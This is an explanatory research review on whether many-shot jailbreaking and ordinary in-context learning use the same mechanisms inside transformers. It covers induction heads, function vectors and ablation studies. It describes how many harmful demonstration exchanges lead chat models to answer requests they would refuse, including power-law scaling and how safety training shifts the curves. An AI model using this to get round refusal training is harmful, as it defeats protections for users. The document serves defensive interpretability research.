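# Do harmful and benign in-context learning use separate mechanisms inside language models?

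## The question and the terms it depends on

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers learned in training). *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the usual example of a prompt that lists English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with an English word on its own. The model supplies the French, although the prompt contains no instruction to translate. The same method works for summarising, arithmetic and arbitrary tasks, and gives users a precise way to control what a model produces.

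A prompt of the same shape can contain exchanges instead of the word pairs. In each exchange, a person asks for something an assistant should refuse, and the assistant helps. The prompt ends with a new, unanswered request of this kind. After enough of these exchanges, a chat model may answer a request that it would otherwise refuse.

Each example exchange in a prompt is a demonstration, or shot. A demonstration is harmful when the assistant in it answers a harmful request, and benign when the request is harmless. Many-shot jailbreaking gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse by first showing it many harmful demonstrations. With both kinds of demonstration, the model appears to continue a repeated pattern. It is much less clear whether it does the same thing internally in both cases, and the answer bears on whether developers can train away the harmful effect and keep the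 benign one.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One of Meta's Llama models, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then adds one token to the end of the text and repeats the computation. The model generates both refusals and French nouns through this process.

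The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream and leaves what was there in place, unless it happens to cancel it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \mathrm{attn}(x^{l}) + \mathrm{ffn}\big(x^{l} + \mathrm{attn}(x^{l})\big)$$

where $x^{l}$ is the stream entering layer $l$, "attn" is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and "ffn" is a feed-forward block that works on each position separately. The picture goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who compare the stream to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through it. It is also roomy. The stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single head often works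 with 64 or 128, so two heads can add their results to separate parts of it and never interact. One vector can therefore hold several signals at once, each along its own direction.

An attention head is a unit that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It assigns a weight to each earlier position and determines what information to carry over from there, and Elhage and colleagues show that these two operations are separable. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and their outputs add up. The feed-forward blocks have no access to other positions, so a demonstration can influence the reply only through attention heads. This holds for both harmful and benign demonstrations, and the dispute is over which heads each kind uses and what happens to the information afterwards. The candidates include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the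 current pattern and predict what followed it.

After its first round of training, a model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then turn it into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations and with reinforcement learning, using a format that marks which text belongs to the system, the user and the assistant. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

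### Intervening on a model

An attention head may be active while a model answers without affecting the answer, because a later layer could cancel its output, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore change something inside the model and observe how this affects the text.

Ablation removes a component's output, or one direction in it, to see which behaviour is lost. The crude version replaces the output with zeros. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider it slightly more principled to replace the output with its average over a dataset, because zero is an arbitrary value.

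Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. Lincroft and colleagues run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then rerun the Colosseum prompt with one activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks.

Steering pushes a model's behaviour in a chosen direction by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Researchers usually build the vector from the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes.

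Results from these tools are easy to over-read. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching can test whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour or whether it is necessary to maintain it. Showing one does not establish the other. Some models also contain backup heads, which contribute to a task only when the head that normally does it fails. In one measured case, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. So if researchers ablate a head and in-context learning barely suffers, that head may still be what normally produces it. An ablation experiment can therefore make a head that serves both harmful and benign in-context learning look as if it serves only one.

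### Where the question came from

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that harmful in-context learning can become much more effective when the prompt contains many demonstrations. Attacks with few demonstrations already existed, but they were weak. Longer ones became possible as the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later. On Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic, five harmful demonstrations had no effect, while 256 worked consistently on tasks from insulting the user to producing violent content. The attack also worked on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

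That result comes from models now long out of date, and newer ones vary. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested four more recent open-weight models with up to 128 demonstrations. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, answers to harmful requests generally became more common as the share of harmful demonstrations rose. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, such answers stayed rare throughout.

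Anil and colleagues also hypothesised that the mechanisms behind many-shot jailbreaking are similar to those behind in-context learning in general. They offered as evidence that both effects grow with the number of demonstrations according to a power law. They warned that if the two share circuits, protecting a model against the attack without harming its ability to learn from examples "may prove challenging".

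Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), goes a little further and suggests that the attack can be seen as a special case of in-context learning. This is plainly right as a definition, since the prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. But it doesn't settle whether the mechanism is the same, because different mechanisms can produce curves of the same form. Anil and colleagues claimed only "some evidence", and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still describes the specific mechanism as unexplained.

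The warning also depends on a second inference, that shared circuits would make training difficult. This inference could fail even if the hypothesis about circuits is correct. Distinguishing the different meanings of "separable" shows how.

### Four grades of separability

Two behaviours are separable if one can be changed while the other stays intact. Researchers test for this in different places, and a result from one place is often reported as though it held everywhere. The experiments on harmful and benign demonstrations fall into four grades of separability.

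Two effects are separable in behaviour when they respond differently to the same change of prompt, which can be tested without access to a model's internals. Dai and Patel gave models 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations in which every reply opened with the same fixed words, then asked a harmful question. They recorded whether the model copied the opening and, separately, whether it answered or refused. When the opening was "Answer:", Llama-3.1-8B copied it in 86.9 per cent of its refusals. The demonstrations had taught it the format but not to comply, so the two effects are separable in that model's behaviour.

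Separability in components means that different attention heads carry the two effects. The natural test is to ablate the heads behind one effect and measure the other. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) illustrates this kind of evidence, though for a different jailbreak and an old model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Ablating certain heads made attacks succeed more often. These are called safety heads, a term for heads whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests less often. Ablating certain other heads, which the paper labels continuation heads, made attacks succeed less often.

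Two effects are separable in representations when different directions in the residual stream carry them. This is a finer distinction than the one between heads, because a single head can contribute to several directions. The best-known example is the refusal direction, whose strength largely determines whether a chat model refuses. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the standard method for finding it, from Arditi and colleagues in 2024, which subtracts the model's average activation at the end of harmless instructions from its average at the end of harmful ones and keeps the layer where the resulting direction works best. If harmful demonstrations act by weakening this direction and word pairs don't affect it, the two effects differ in representation even if the same heads process both prompts.

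Harmful and benign in-context learning are separable in training if developers can train one away and keep the other. This kind of separability matters most to anyone defending a model. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist harmful demonstrations and then checking whether it could still learn an unfamiliar task from examples alone.

### How the grades come apart

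Suppose the same attention heads pick up whatever pattern the demonstrations show, whether translating French nouns or complying with harmful requests, and add it to the residual stream. A later layer then passes the pattern to the output unless a strong refusal signal is present. Ablating the heads would destroy both behaviours, so they are inseparable at the level of components. But a developer could train only the later layer to make the model refuse harmful requests however many demonstrations come first, without affecting translation. The two behaviours would therefore be separable by training even though they share heads.

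Gemma-4-31B behaves somewhat like this. In Dai and Patel's experiment, it almost never copied the demonstrated opening when it refused, but often did when it complied. When the opening was a cheerful offer to help, it appeared in 0.1 per cent of refusals and 52.1 per cent of compliant replies. Dai and Patel interpret this as refusal in Gemma overriding everything the demonstrations taught. Their interpretation fits the sketch, but they infer it from outputs and leave the internal mechanism to later work.

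Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, have a case with evidence from inside the model, for a different pair of behaviours. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct they found that many of the heads that support refusal also support hallucination, the production of false statements. The overlap has consequences. When they fine-tuned the model on harmless commonsense questions, the share of harmful requests it answered on a standard benchmark, AdvBench, rose from 0.77 to 9.23 per cent. They then isolated the features inside the shared heads that had to do with refusal, and removed from every training update $g$ its component in the subspace those features span:

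$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_{\text{refusal}}(g)$$

With this restriction the model answered 0.58 per cent of the harmful requests. It also learned the task, improving from 45.8 to 82.7 per cent on the commonsense questions, compared with 59.2 per cent after unrestricted training. So although the two behaviours used overlapping heads, training could change one and spare the other when it was restricted according to the difference in their representations. This is one method tested on two small models, and neither behaviour is in-context learning, but it shows that behaviours with shared heads are not always inseparable in training.

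Training can also remove a behaviour but leave the mechanism that produced it in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model, to prefer non-toxic text. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the internal vectors that promote toxic words barely changed. The model had learned to avoid the states that activate them, and a simple change brought the toxicity back. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later examined four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found this explanation incomplete, partly because it attributes toxicity to too few neurons. The general point that a mechanism can remain after its effect disappears still holds.

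Finding a component also does not show where to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes this point about work that locates a fact inside a model and then edits the model there. A successful edit at that spot does not show that the spot was necessary or the best place to edit. Similarly, a map of the attention heads that respond to harmful demonstrations would be useful to a developer, but it would not show how to train the model to resist jailbreaks.

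### Three views

One view is that harmful demonstrations work by ordinary in-context learning, in which the model learns "answer the request" as a task through the same mechanisms it uses to learn translation from examples. A second view is that they mainly suppress refusal, and the model then complies because it is already inclined to help. A third is that they shift the model's persona, the character whose traits and dispositions it adopts when writing the assistant's replies. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) gives a mathematical account similar to this third view, in which each harmful demonstration adds evidence for a harmful mode of behaviour and each benign one counts against it.

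Few authors defend any of these views as a claim about whether the mechanisms are separate. Anil and colleagues come closest, with a hypothesis and a conditional warning. Most work on refusal directions was meant to explain refusal, and most work on personas was meant to explain how a prompt changes a model's character, so the case for each view has to come from findings reported for other purposes. The views also overlap. Ordinary in-context learning heads could process the harmful demonstrations, and the result could still affect the output by weakening the refusal direction. In that case the first view would be right about components and the refusal view would be right about representations.

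## How a model learns an ordinary task from examples

Researchers have studied in-context learning mostly on small, harmless tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Most of this work focuses on induction heads and on task vectors or function vectors, which condense the examples into one internal signal that represents the task. Other accounts describe the process more abstractly, as implicit gradient descent or Bayesian inference, and do not by themselves identify particular attention heads.

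### Copying what came next

If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, a model with an induction head will tend to predict B. This takes two attention heads in different layers, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how they work together.

The first head, in an earlier layer, copies information from each token to the position just after it. The residual stream at B's position therefore carries a mark showing that A came before. The second head, called the induction head, acts at the second A. It compares the current token with the marks at earlier positions, finds the match at B, and gives that position most of its attention. It then copies B's identity forward, which makes the model more likely to produce B next. A standard model with a single layer can't build this circuit, because the second head needs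 the first head's output.

If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again, even if the two never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on a string of random tokens repeated twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. On ordinary text, such a head helps a model continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat on the mat".

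Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. For this to be true, the heads would need to complete a pattern even when the earlier tokens only resemble the current ones.

The researchers studied 34 models, saving snapshots during training. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's prediction error on the 500th token of a text and its error on the 50th, since a model that uses its context well should predict later tokens more accurately. In models with more than one layer, the improvement grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) within a short window early in training, and induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models developed hardly any in-context learning and no induction heads. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form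 an induction head, in-context learning appeared too. In small models that had only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The new heads also introduced an error. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". After the window, models became worse at predicting "Potter" there, as expected from a mechanism that copies earlier text.

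The evidence was weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they acknowledged that other circuits combining heads across layers might have formed in the same window. They did find some suggestive heads. One head in a 40-layer model copied random sequences and also attended to matching words across English, French and German. Another handled a made-up classification task, in which each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit and labelled the combination with a number from 0 to 3. It placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right kind. So induction heads can take part in fairly abstract tasks, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning they carry out.

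### One vector for the task

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model compresses its examples into a single vector and then applies that vector to the query. This is hard to test in a normal run because the activations at the end of the prompt may already depend on the query, and the later layers can still use the examples. The researchers split the computation into two runs to address both problems.

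In a capital-naming task, for example, the model first receives several pairs such as "France → Paris", followed by a dummy query, which is a different country from the one in the real query, and an arrow. The researchers record the residual stream at this final arrow partway through the layers. This recording is the task vector. In the second run, the model receives only the real query and an arrow. At the same layer, the researchers replace the residual stream at the arrow with the task vector, and the remaining layers finish the computation. The vector can't contain the real query, which was absent from the first run, and it is the second run's only source of information from the examples.

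LLaMA 13B, an early Meta model, named the right capital 17 per cent of the time with no examples, 84 per cent with the task vector and 86 per cent with the examples. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the vector preserved about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that examples gave. The swap worked best at an intermediate layer in every model.

Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the examples conflict. They gave a model examples that turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, and inserted a task vector for turning them into "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. On two other pairs of tasks, it followed the inserted vector 77 and 78 per cent of the time. The later layers therefore relied mainly on the vector, even when the examples were still in the prompt.

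These were simple tasks with one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the model forms the vector or how the later layers use it.

### Tracing the vector to attention heads

At about the same time, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that supply the task information. For each head, they computed its average output at the end of many prompts showing a task. They then spoiled the prompts by shuffling the answers, so that countries no longer matched their capitals, and reran the model on a spoiled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average from the intact ones. If the right answer became more likely, the head was carrying information about the task. The score for a head $a$ is

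$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the spoiled prompt, $\bar{a}^{t}$ is the head's average output on intact prompts for task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer $y$. CIE stands for causal indirect effect.

Only a few heads scored highly, and the same ones did so across many tasks. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, Todd and colleagues kept the top ten. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

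$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{t}$$

with $\mathcal{A}$ the set of chosen heads. They add it to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. A task vector, by contrast, replaces the stream at that position.

Adding the function vector to a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduces. On the capitals task, accuracy with the vector and no examples was 83.2 per cent.

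The vector also works in ordinary text. Given a sentence about what comes to mind when you think of the Netherlands, GPT-J normally continues with tulips, windmills and cheese. With the capitals vector added, it continues with Amsterdam. The model already has this fact, and the vector makes it retrieve the capital instead of something else about the country. Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, which suggests that it triggers further computation rather than just raising the probability of certain words.

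Function vectors can sometimes be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for giving the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item and subtracted the vector for copying the first. The resulting vector should make GPT-J name the capital of the last country, and it did so 60 per cent of the time. When GPT-J was given ten examples of the task instead, it was right 32 per cent of the time. Other combinations failed.

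### Which heads matter for few-shot tasks

The two lines of work attributed in-context learning to different attention heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by giving the model the same 50 random tokens twice in a row and measuring how much, during the repeat, the head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. For function vectors, they used the score from Todd and colleagues, averaged over 37 tasks. They took the top 2 per cent of heads on each score.

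Seven of the twelve models had no head in both the induction and function-vector groups, and in the other five the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. A researcher who ablates more and more of the heads with high induction scores will therefore eventually remove function-vector heads too.

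Yin and Steinhardt first chose which heads to ablate by score alone, replaced each one's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy far more than removing induction heads, which still reduced it more than removing random heads. They then repeated the experiment but spared the top heads of the other kind. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

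The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who measured in-context learning by the difference in prediction error between early and late tokens. Using that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the small models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. A model can become better at predicting the 500th token of a web page without becoming better at learning a task from ten examples.

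The two kinds of head also seem to be connected during training. In the Pythia models, whose developers published versions saved along the way, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which then fell. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that some heads may do both jobs, but this fits poorly with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

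Backup heads could still be masking a contribution from induction heads. The models are also small by current standards, and the results don't show how far the trend with size continues.

### Recognising a task and learning it

A prompt that teaches a model to classify film reviews shows it the possible answers, "positive" and "negative", and which reviews receive which answer. Identifying the possible labels is called task recognition, and working out how inputs map to labels is called task learning. Researchers separated the two in 2023 by altering the examples. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads responsible for each.

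They used the fact that each word in the vocabulary has a direction in the residual stream that raises its probability. The directions for a task's labels span a small subspace. A head scores highly for task recognition if a large part of its output lies in that subspace, and highly for task learning if the part in the subspace points towards the correct label and away from the others:

$$\mathrm{TR}(a) = \lVert P_Y a \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL}(a) = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P_Y a \rVert}$$

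Here $a$ is the head's output, $u_y$ is the direction for label $y$, $y^*$ is the correct label, and $P_Y$ projects onto the subspace of the labels.

Yang and colleagues ablated the top 3 per cent of heads on each score in Llama3-8B and tested the model on seven classification datasets. Ablating the task recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100 to about 20 per cent, and accuracy fell with it. Ablating the task learning heads cut that share by only about 10 per cent, but cut accuracy by about 30 per cent. The model still usually gave a valid label, but more often the wrong one.

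Changing the examples gave consistent results. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving no usable mapping, removing the task learning heads made little difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, removing the task recognition heads made little difference.

Yang and colleagues identified the heads separately for each of the seven datasets and compared every pair of datasets. The task recognition heads and the induction heads each overlapped far more between datasets than the task learning heads did. A model seems to use much the same heads from one dataset to the next to work out what kind of answer a prompt calls for, while the heads it uses to work out which answer is right vary more.

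Induction heads are more closely tied to task recognition than to task learning. The top 10 per cent of induction heads ranked on average at about the top 20 per cent for task recognition but only at about the top 50 per cent for task learning, and removing them had a similar effect to removing the task recognition heads. This may explain why some researchers have reported "false induction heads", which promote wrong labels from the examples, since a head that promotes every label in the prompt also promotes the wrong ones.

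That ablation result seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, who found that induction heads hardly matter when the function-vector heads are left intact. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of heads, because a set picked by induction score alone can include heads that also act as function-vector heads. The tasks also differ, and classification prompts suit a copying mechanism because they repeat the same few labels. Yang and colleagues also cite Yin and Steinhardt as finding a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, but that paper found little or no overlap, only a correlation between induction scores and function-vector scores.

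In classification, adding the outputs of the task recognition heads to a prompt with no examples recovered most of the benefit of examples. Adding the outputs of the task learning heads helped less. When the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment, the outputs of the task learning heads helped more. Free writing has no fixed set of labels to recognise, and a reply to a harmful request is more like a review than a label.

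### Does one task have one vector?

If a function vector represented the task itself, it would be the same whether the model learned the task from instructions or from examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They extracted function vectors from short written instructions, such as one to map a country to its capital, and compared them with vectors from examples. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts with neither instructions nor examples from below 20 to above 50 per cent. But they came from mostly different heads than the example vectors. The top 20 heads for each method had seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B.

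Adding both vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. The evidence is mixed, because adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models. Davidson and colleagues stress that their method could have missed a common representation.

Their comparison of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant, bears more directly on jailbreaks. Instruction vectors worked much better after post-training. The heads that respond to examples seemed not to adapt, and the number of heads that respond to both examples and instructions stayed the same. At least in these small models, the mechanism for learning from examples forms before post-training and remains largely intact afterward.

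Function vectors also depend on the format of the prompt. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, from open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by format and hardly at all by relation.

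One of their tests used a prompt that mixed opposites with translation into French and ended with "salty". A function vector for opposites taken from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but one taken from multiple-choice examples mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. The researchers also took what they call concept vectors from heads chosen because their outputs stayed similar across formats. A concept vector taken from multiple-choice examples still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. The top 20 function-vector heads and the top 20 concept-vector heads had at most four in common in any of the four models, and the concept-vector heads had little causal effect on in-context learning.

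Todd and colleagues had found function vectors fairly robust to changes in prompt layout. Across 20 other templates, adding the vector to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6.2 to 40 per cent. But those templates varied the prefixes and separators around the examples, a smaller change than turning an open question into a multiple-choice one.

A single vector is also limited in what it can express. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an injected task vector works like one example, a weighted mixture of the originals. In a simplified transformer that they analyse mathematically, one such example lets the model apply only a rank-one mapping, a matrix $W$ whose outputs all lie along a single line. Suppose a task swaps $x$ and $y$, so that $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$. Both are outputs of $W$, so they lie on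 the same line and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. Such a mapping can copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't perform any other swap.

The prediction held in a real language model. Given ten examples, Llama-7B learned to switch the case of a letter ("a" to "A", "B" to "b") with 100 per cent accuracy. With the task vector in place of the examples, it scored 55 per cent, usually producing the right letter but not the right case. Separate vectors for upper and lower case scored 91 and 99 per cent. Task vectors also did well on copying, and fairly well on opposites, which resemble a reversal of sign. Injecting several vectors helped a little, raising Llama-13B's accuracy on swap tasks with four examples from 70.4 to 72.5 per cent.

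Researchers also differ on when a vector counts as capturing a task. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) requires the model to be nearly as accurate with the vector as with real examples, and more accurate than with no examples. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes that the model's output probabilities with the vector should also match its output probabilities with the examples.

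### What a comparison has to specify

Ordinary in-context learning involves several partly distinct mechanisms, so anyone who claims that harmful demonstrations use the same machinery has to specify which mechanism they mean. If a many-shot jailbreak still worked after researchers ablated a model's induction heads, that would not show that the jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning use different mechanisms, because few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters also largely survives that ablation. Function-vector heads would be a better target. But task learning heads vary from one harmless dataset to the next, so a difference in heads between harmful and benign demonstrations is weak evidence of separate mechanisms unless it is larger than the difference between two benign tasks.

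Most of the results above come from pairs of words, while harmful demonstrations are conversations. A function vector from word pairs could be nearly orthogonal to one from harmful conversations just because the prompts are formatted differently. A fair comparison would use benign conversations in the same format, as in Dai and Patel's behavioural experiment.

Experiments on task vectors and function vectors mostly used ten or fewer examples with short answers, while many-shot jailbreaks use hundreds. If a task vector behaves like a single example, it is not obvious how it could produce the jailbreak's effect, which keeps growing with more demonstrations, although a vector formed from more examples might be stronger.

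## The view that harmful demonstrations work by ordinary in-context learning

The evidence for this view comes mostly from models' outputs. Anil and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, the size of the model, the format of the prompt and the amount of safety training, and measured how the probability of a harmful reply changed. They did not look for the attention heads responsible. But if harmful demonstrations work by the same mechanism as word pairs, both should respond similarly to these changes, and to some extent they do.

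### A power law with a slope and an intercept

In a small sample, an attack that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts looks like one that never succeeds. Anil and colleagues therefore measured the probability a model gives to a particular harmful reply, which can rise long before the reply ever appears. They took the negative logarithm of this probability, which falls towards zero as the reply becomes certain, and averaged it over many requests. After $n$ demonstrations the average was close to

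$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $C$ sets the starting resistance, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $K$ is the level the curve approaches as the number of demonstrations grows. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes. $C$ determines the line's intercept and $\alpha$ its slope.

The law held for insults, answers to personality questionnaires that test for traits such as psychopathy, and four categories of misuse. The slopes for the four misuse categories were similar, although the requests had little in common. Six harmless benchmarks, including tests of logic, trivia and common sense, also followed power laws. But the harmless tests used the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, and most of the harmful ones used Claude 2.0 itself, so the results show that the curves have the same form,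 but not that one model learns both kinds of task at the same speed.

Suppose $K = 0$, $C = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. With one demonstration the formula gives 4, which corresponds to a probability of about 2 per cent. An attacker needs 64 demonstrations to bring this down to 0.5, a probability of about 61 per cent, because $4/\sqrt{64} = 0.5$. When $K = 0$, the number required for any target $L$ is $(C/L)^{1/\alpha}$, so $C$ affects the base and $\alpha$ affects the exponent.

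| Intercept $C$ | Slope $\alpha$ | Demonstrations to reach 0.5 (about 61%) | Demonstrations to reach 0.1 (about 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 64 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 256 | 6,400 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4,096 | 2,560,000 |

Doubling the intercept quadruples the number of demonstrations an attacker needs, whatever the target, while halving the slope squares that number. A developer who raises only the intercept therefore increases the number by a fixed factor, which a larger context window can cancel. If the slope fell to zero, extra demonstrations would not help the attacker.

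The simple formula fails when there are no demonstrations, because $n^{-\alpha}$ is then infinite. Anil and colleagues also fitted a version that replaces $n$ with $1 + n/n_c$, where $n_c$ is another fitted constant. This version is finite at zero and described one of the personality questionnaires well even with few demonstrations.

### Format and model size

Changing how the prompt labelled the two speakers shifted the intercept substantially but hardly changed the slope. This is consistent with the model learning the pattern at the same speed from a different starting point.

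Anil and colleagues also tested how a model handles unfamiliar speaker labels. They computed the average difference between its activations at the user label and at the assistant label over 1,000 conversations, then replaced the labels in other conversations with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at the new words came to align with the direction for the correct speaker. So the model can infer a dialogue's format from context. But these conversations were not jailbreaks, and learning who is speaking is a different task from learning to comply with harmful requests.

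Model size provides a weaker parallel. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from harmful demonstrations, with steeper slopes. Anil and colleagues report that larger models are also better at learning many tasks in context. But in an appendix, they fitted a joint law for model size and number of examples to two harmless benchmarks, for truthfulness and school mathematics, using an older family with up to 52 billion parameters. In that law, the slope is the same at every size, and a larger model only lowers the level the curve approaches. The law did not fit the psychopathy questionnaire. With so few tasks, the difference may have nothing to do with harm, but it means that larger models do not learn faster on every harmless task.

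### A simple mechanism that gives a power law

Anil and colleagues also derived predictions from a toy model of attention. In the model, early layers gather the information in each demonstration at its last token. A single attention head in a middle layer attends equally to those tokens and writes their average at the end of the prompt. The remaining layers combine this average with the request to produce a reply. The model simplifies findings from research on task vectors and function vectors, and an induction head continuing a repeated sequence is a special case of it.

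Let $v_i$ be what the head would write if it attended only to demonstration $i$. After $n$ demonstrations it writes

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

As $n$ grows, this average settles towards a fixed vector $v$. It fluctuates around $v$, and the variance of the fluctuations shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If $f$ is the probability of a harmful reply as a function of what the later layers receive, small fluctuations in opposite directions cancel on average. What remains comes from the curvature of $f$ and is proportional to the variance:

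$$\mathbb{E}[f(x + h_n)] = f(x + v) + \frac{c}{n} + O(n^{-3/2})$$

where $x$ represents the request and $c$ is a constant. The probability therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of −1. A similar term arises if the head gives some of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, because that share also shrinks roughly as $1/n$.

This derivation doesn't depend on whether the demonstrations are harmful, so it fits the view that harmful and benign demonstrations work the same way. But it gives only one exponent, whereas Anil and colleagues measured slopes that varied with model size. They left testing these mechanisms in real models to future work.

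### Safety training moves the intercept

Anil and colleagues measured the curves at several points during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, so a harmful reply became less likely after few or no demonstrations, but the slope did not fall. In the table, this is a move from the first row towards the second, not the third.

Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates probability on its most likely replies, and this alone could have raised the intercept. To check, the researchers rescaled Claude 2.0's probabilities by different amounts. The best setting lowered the intercept by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

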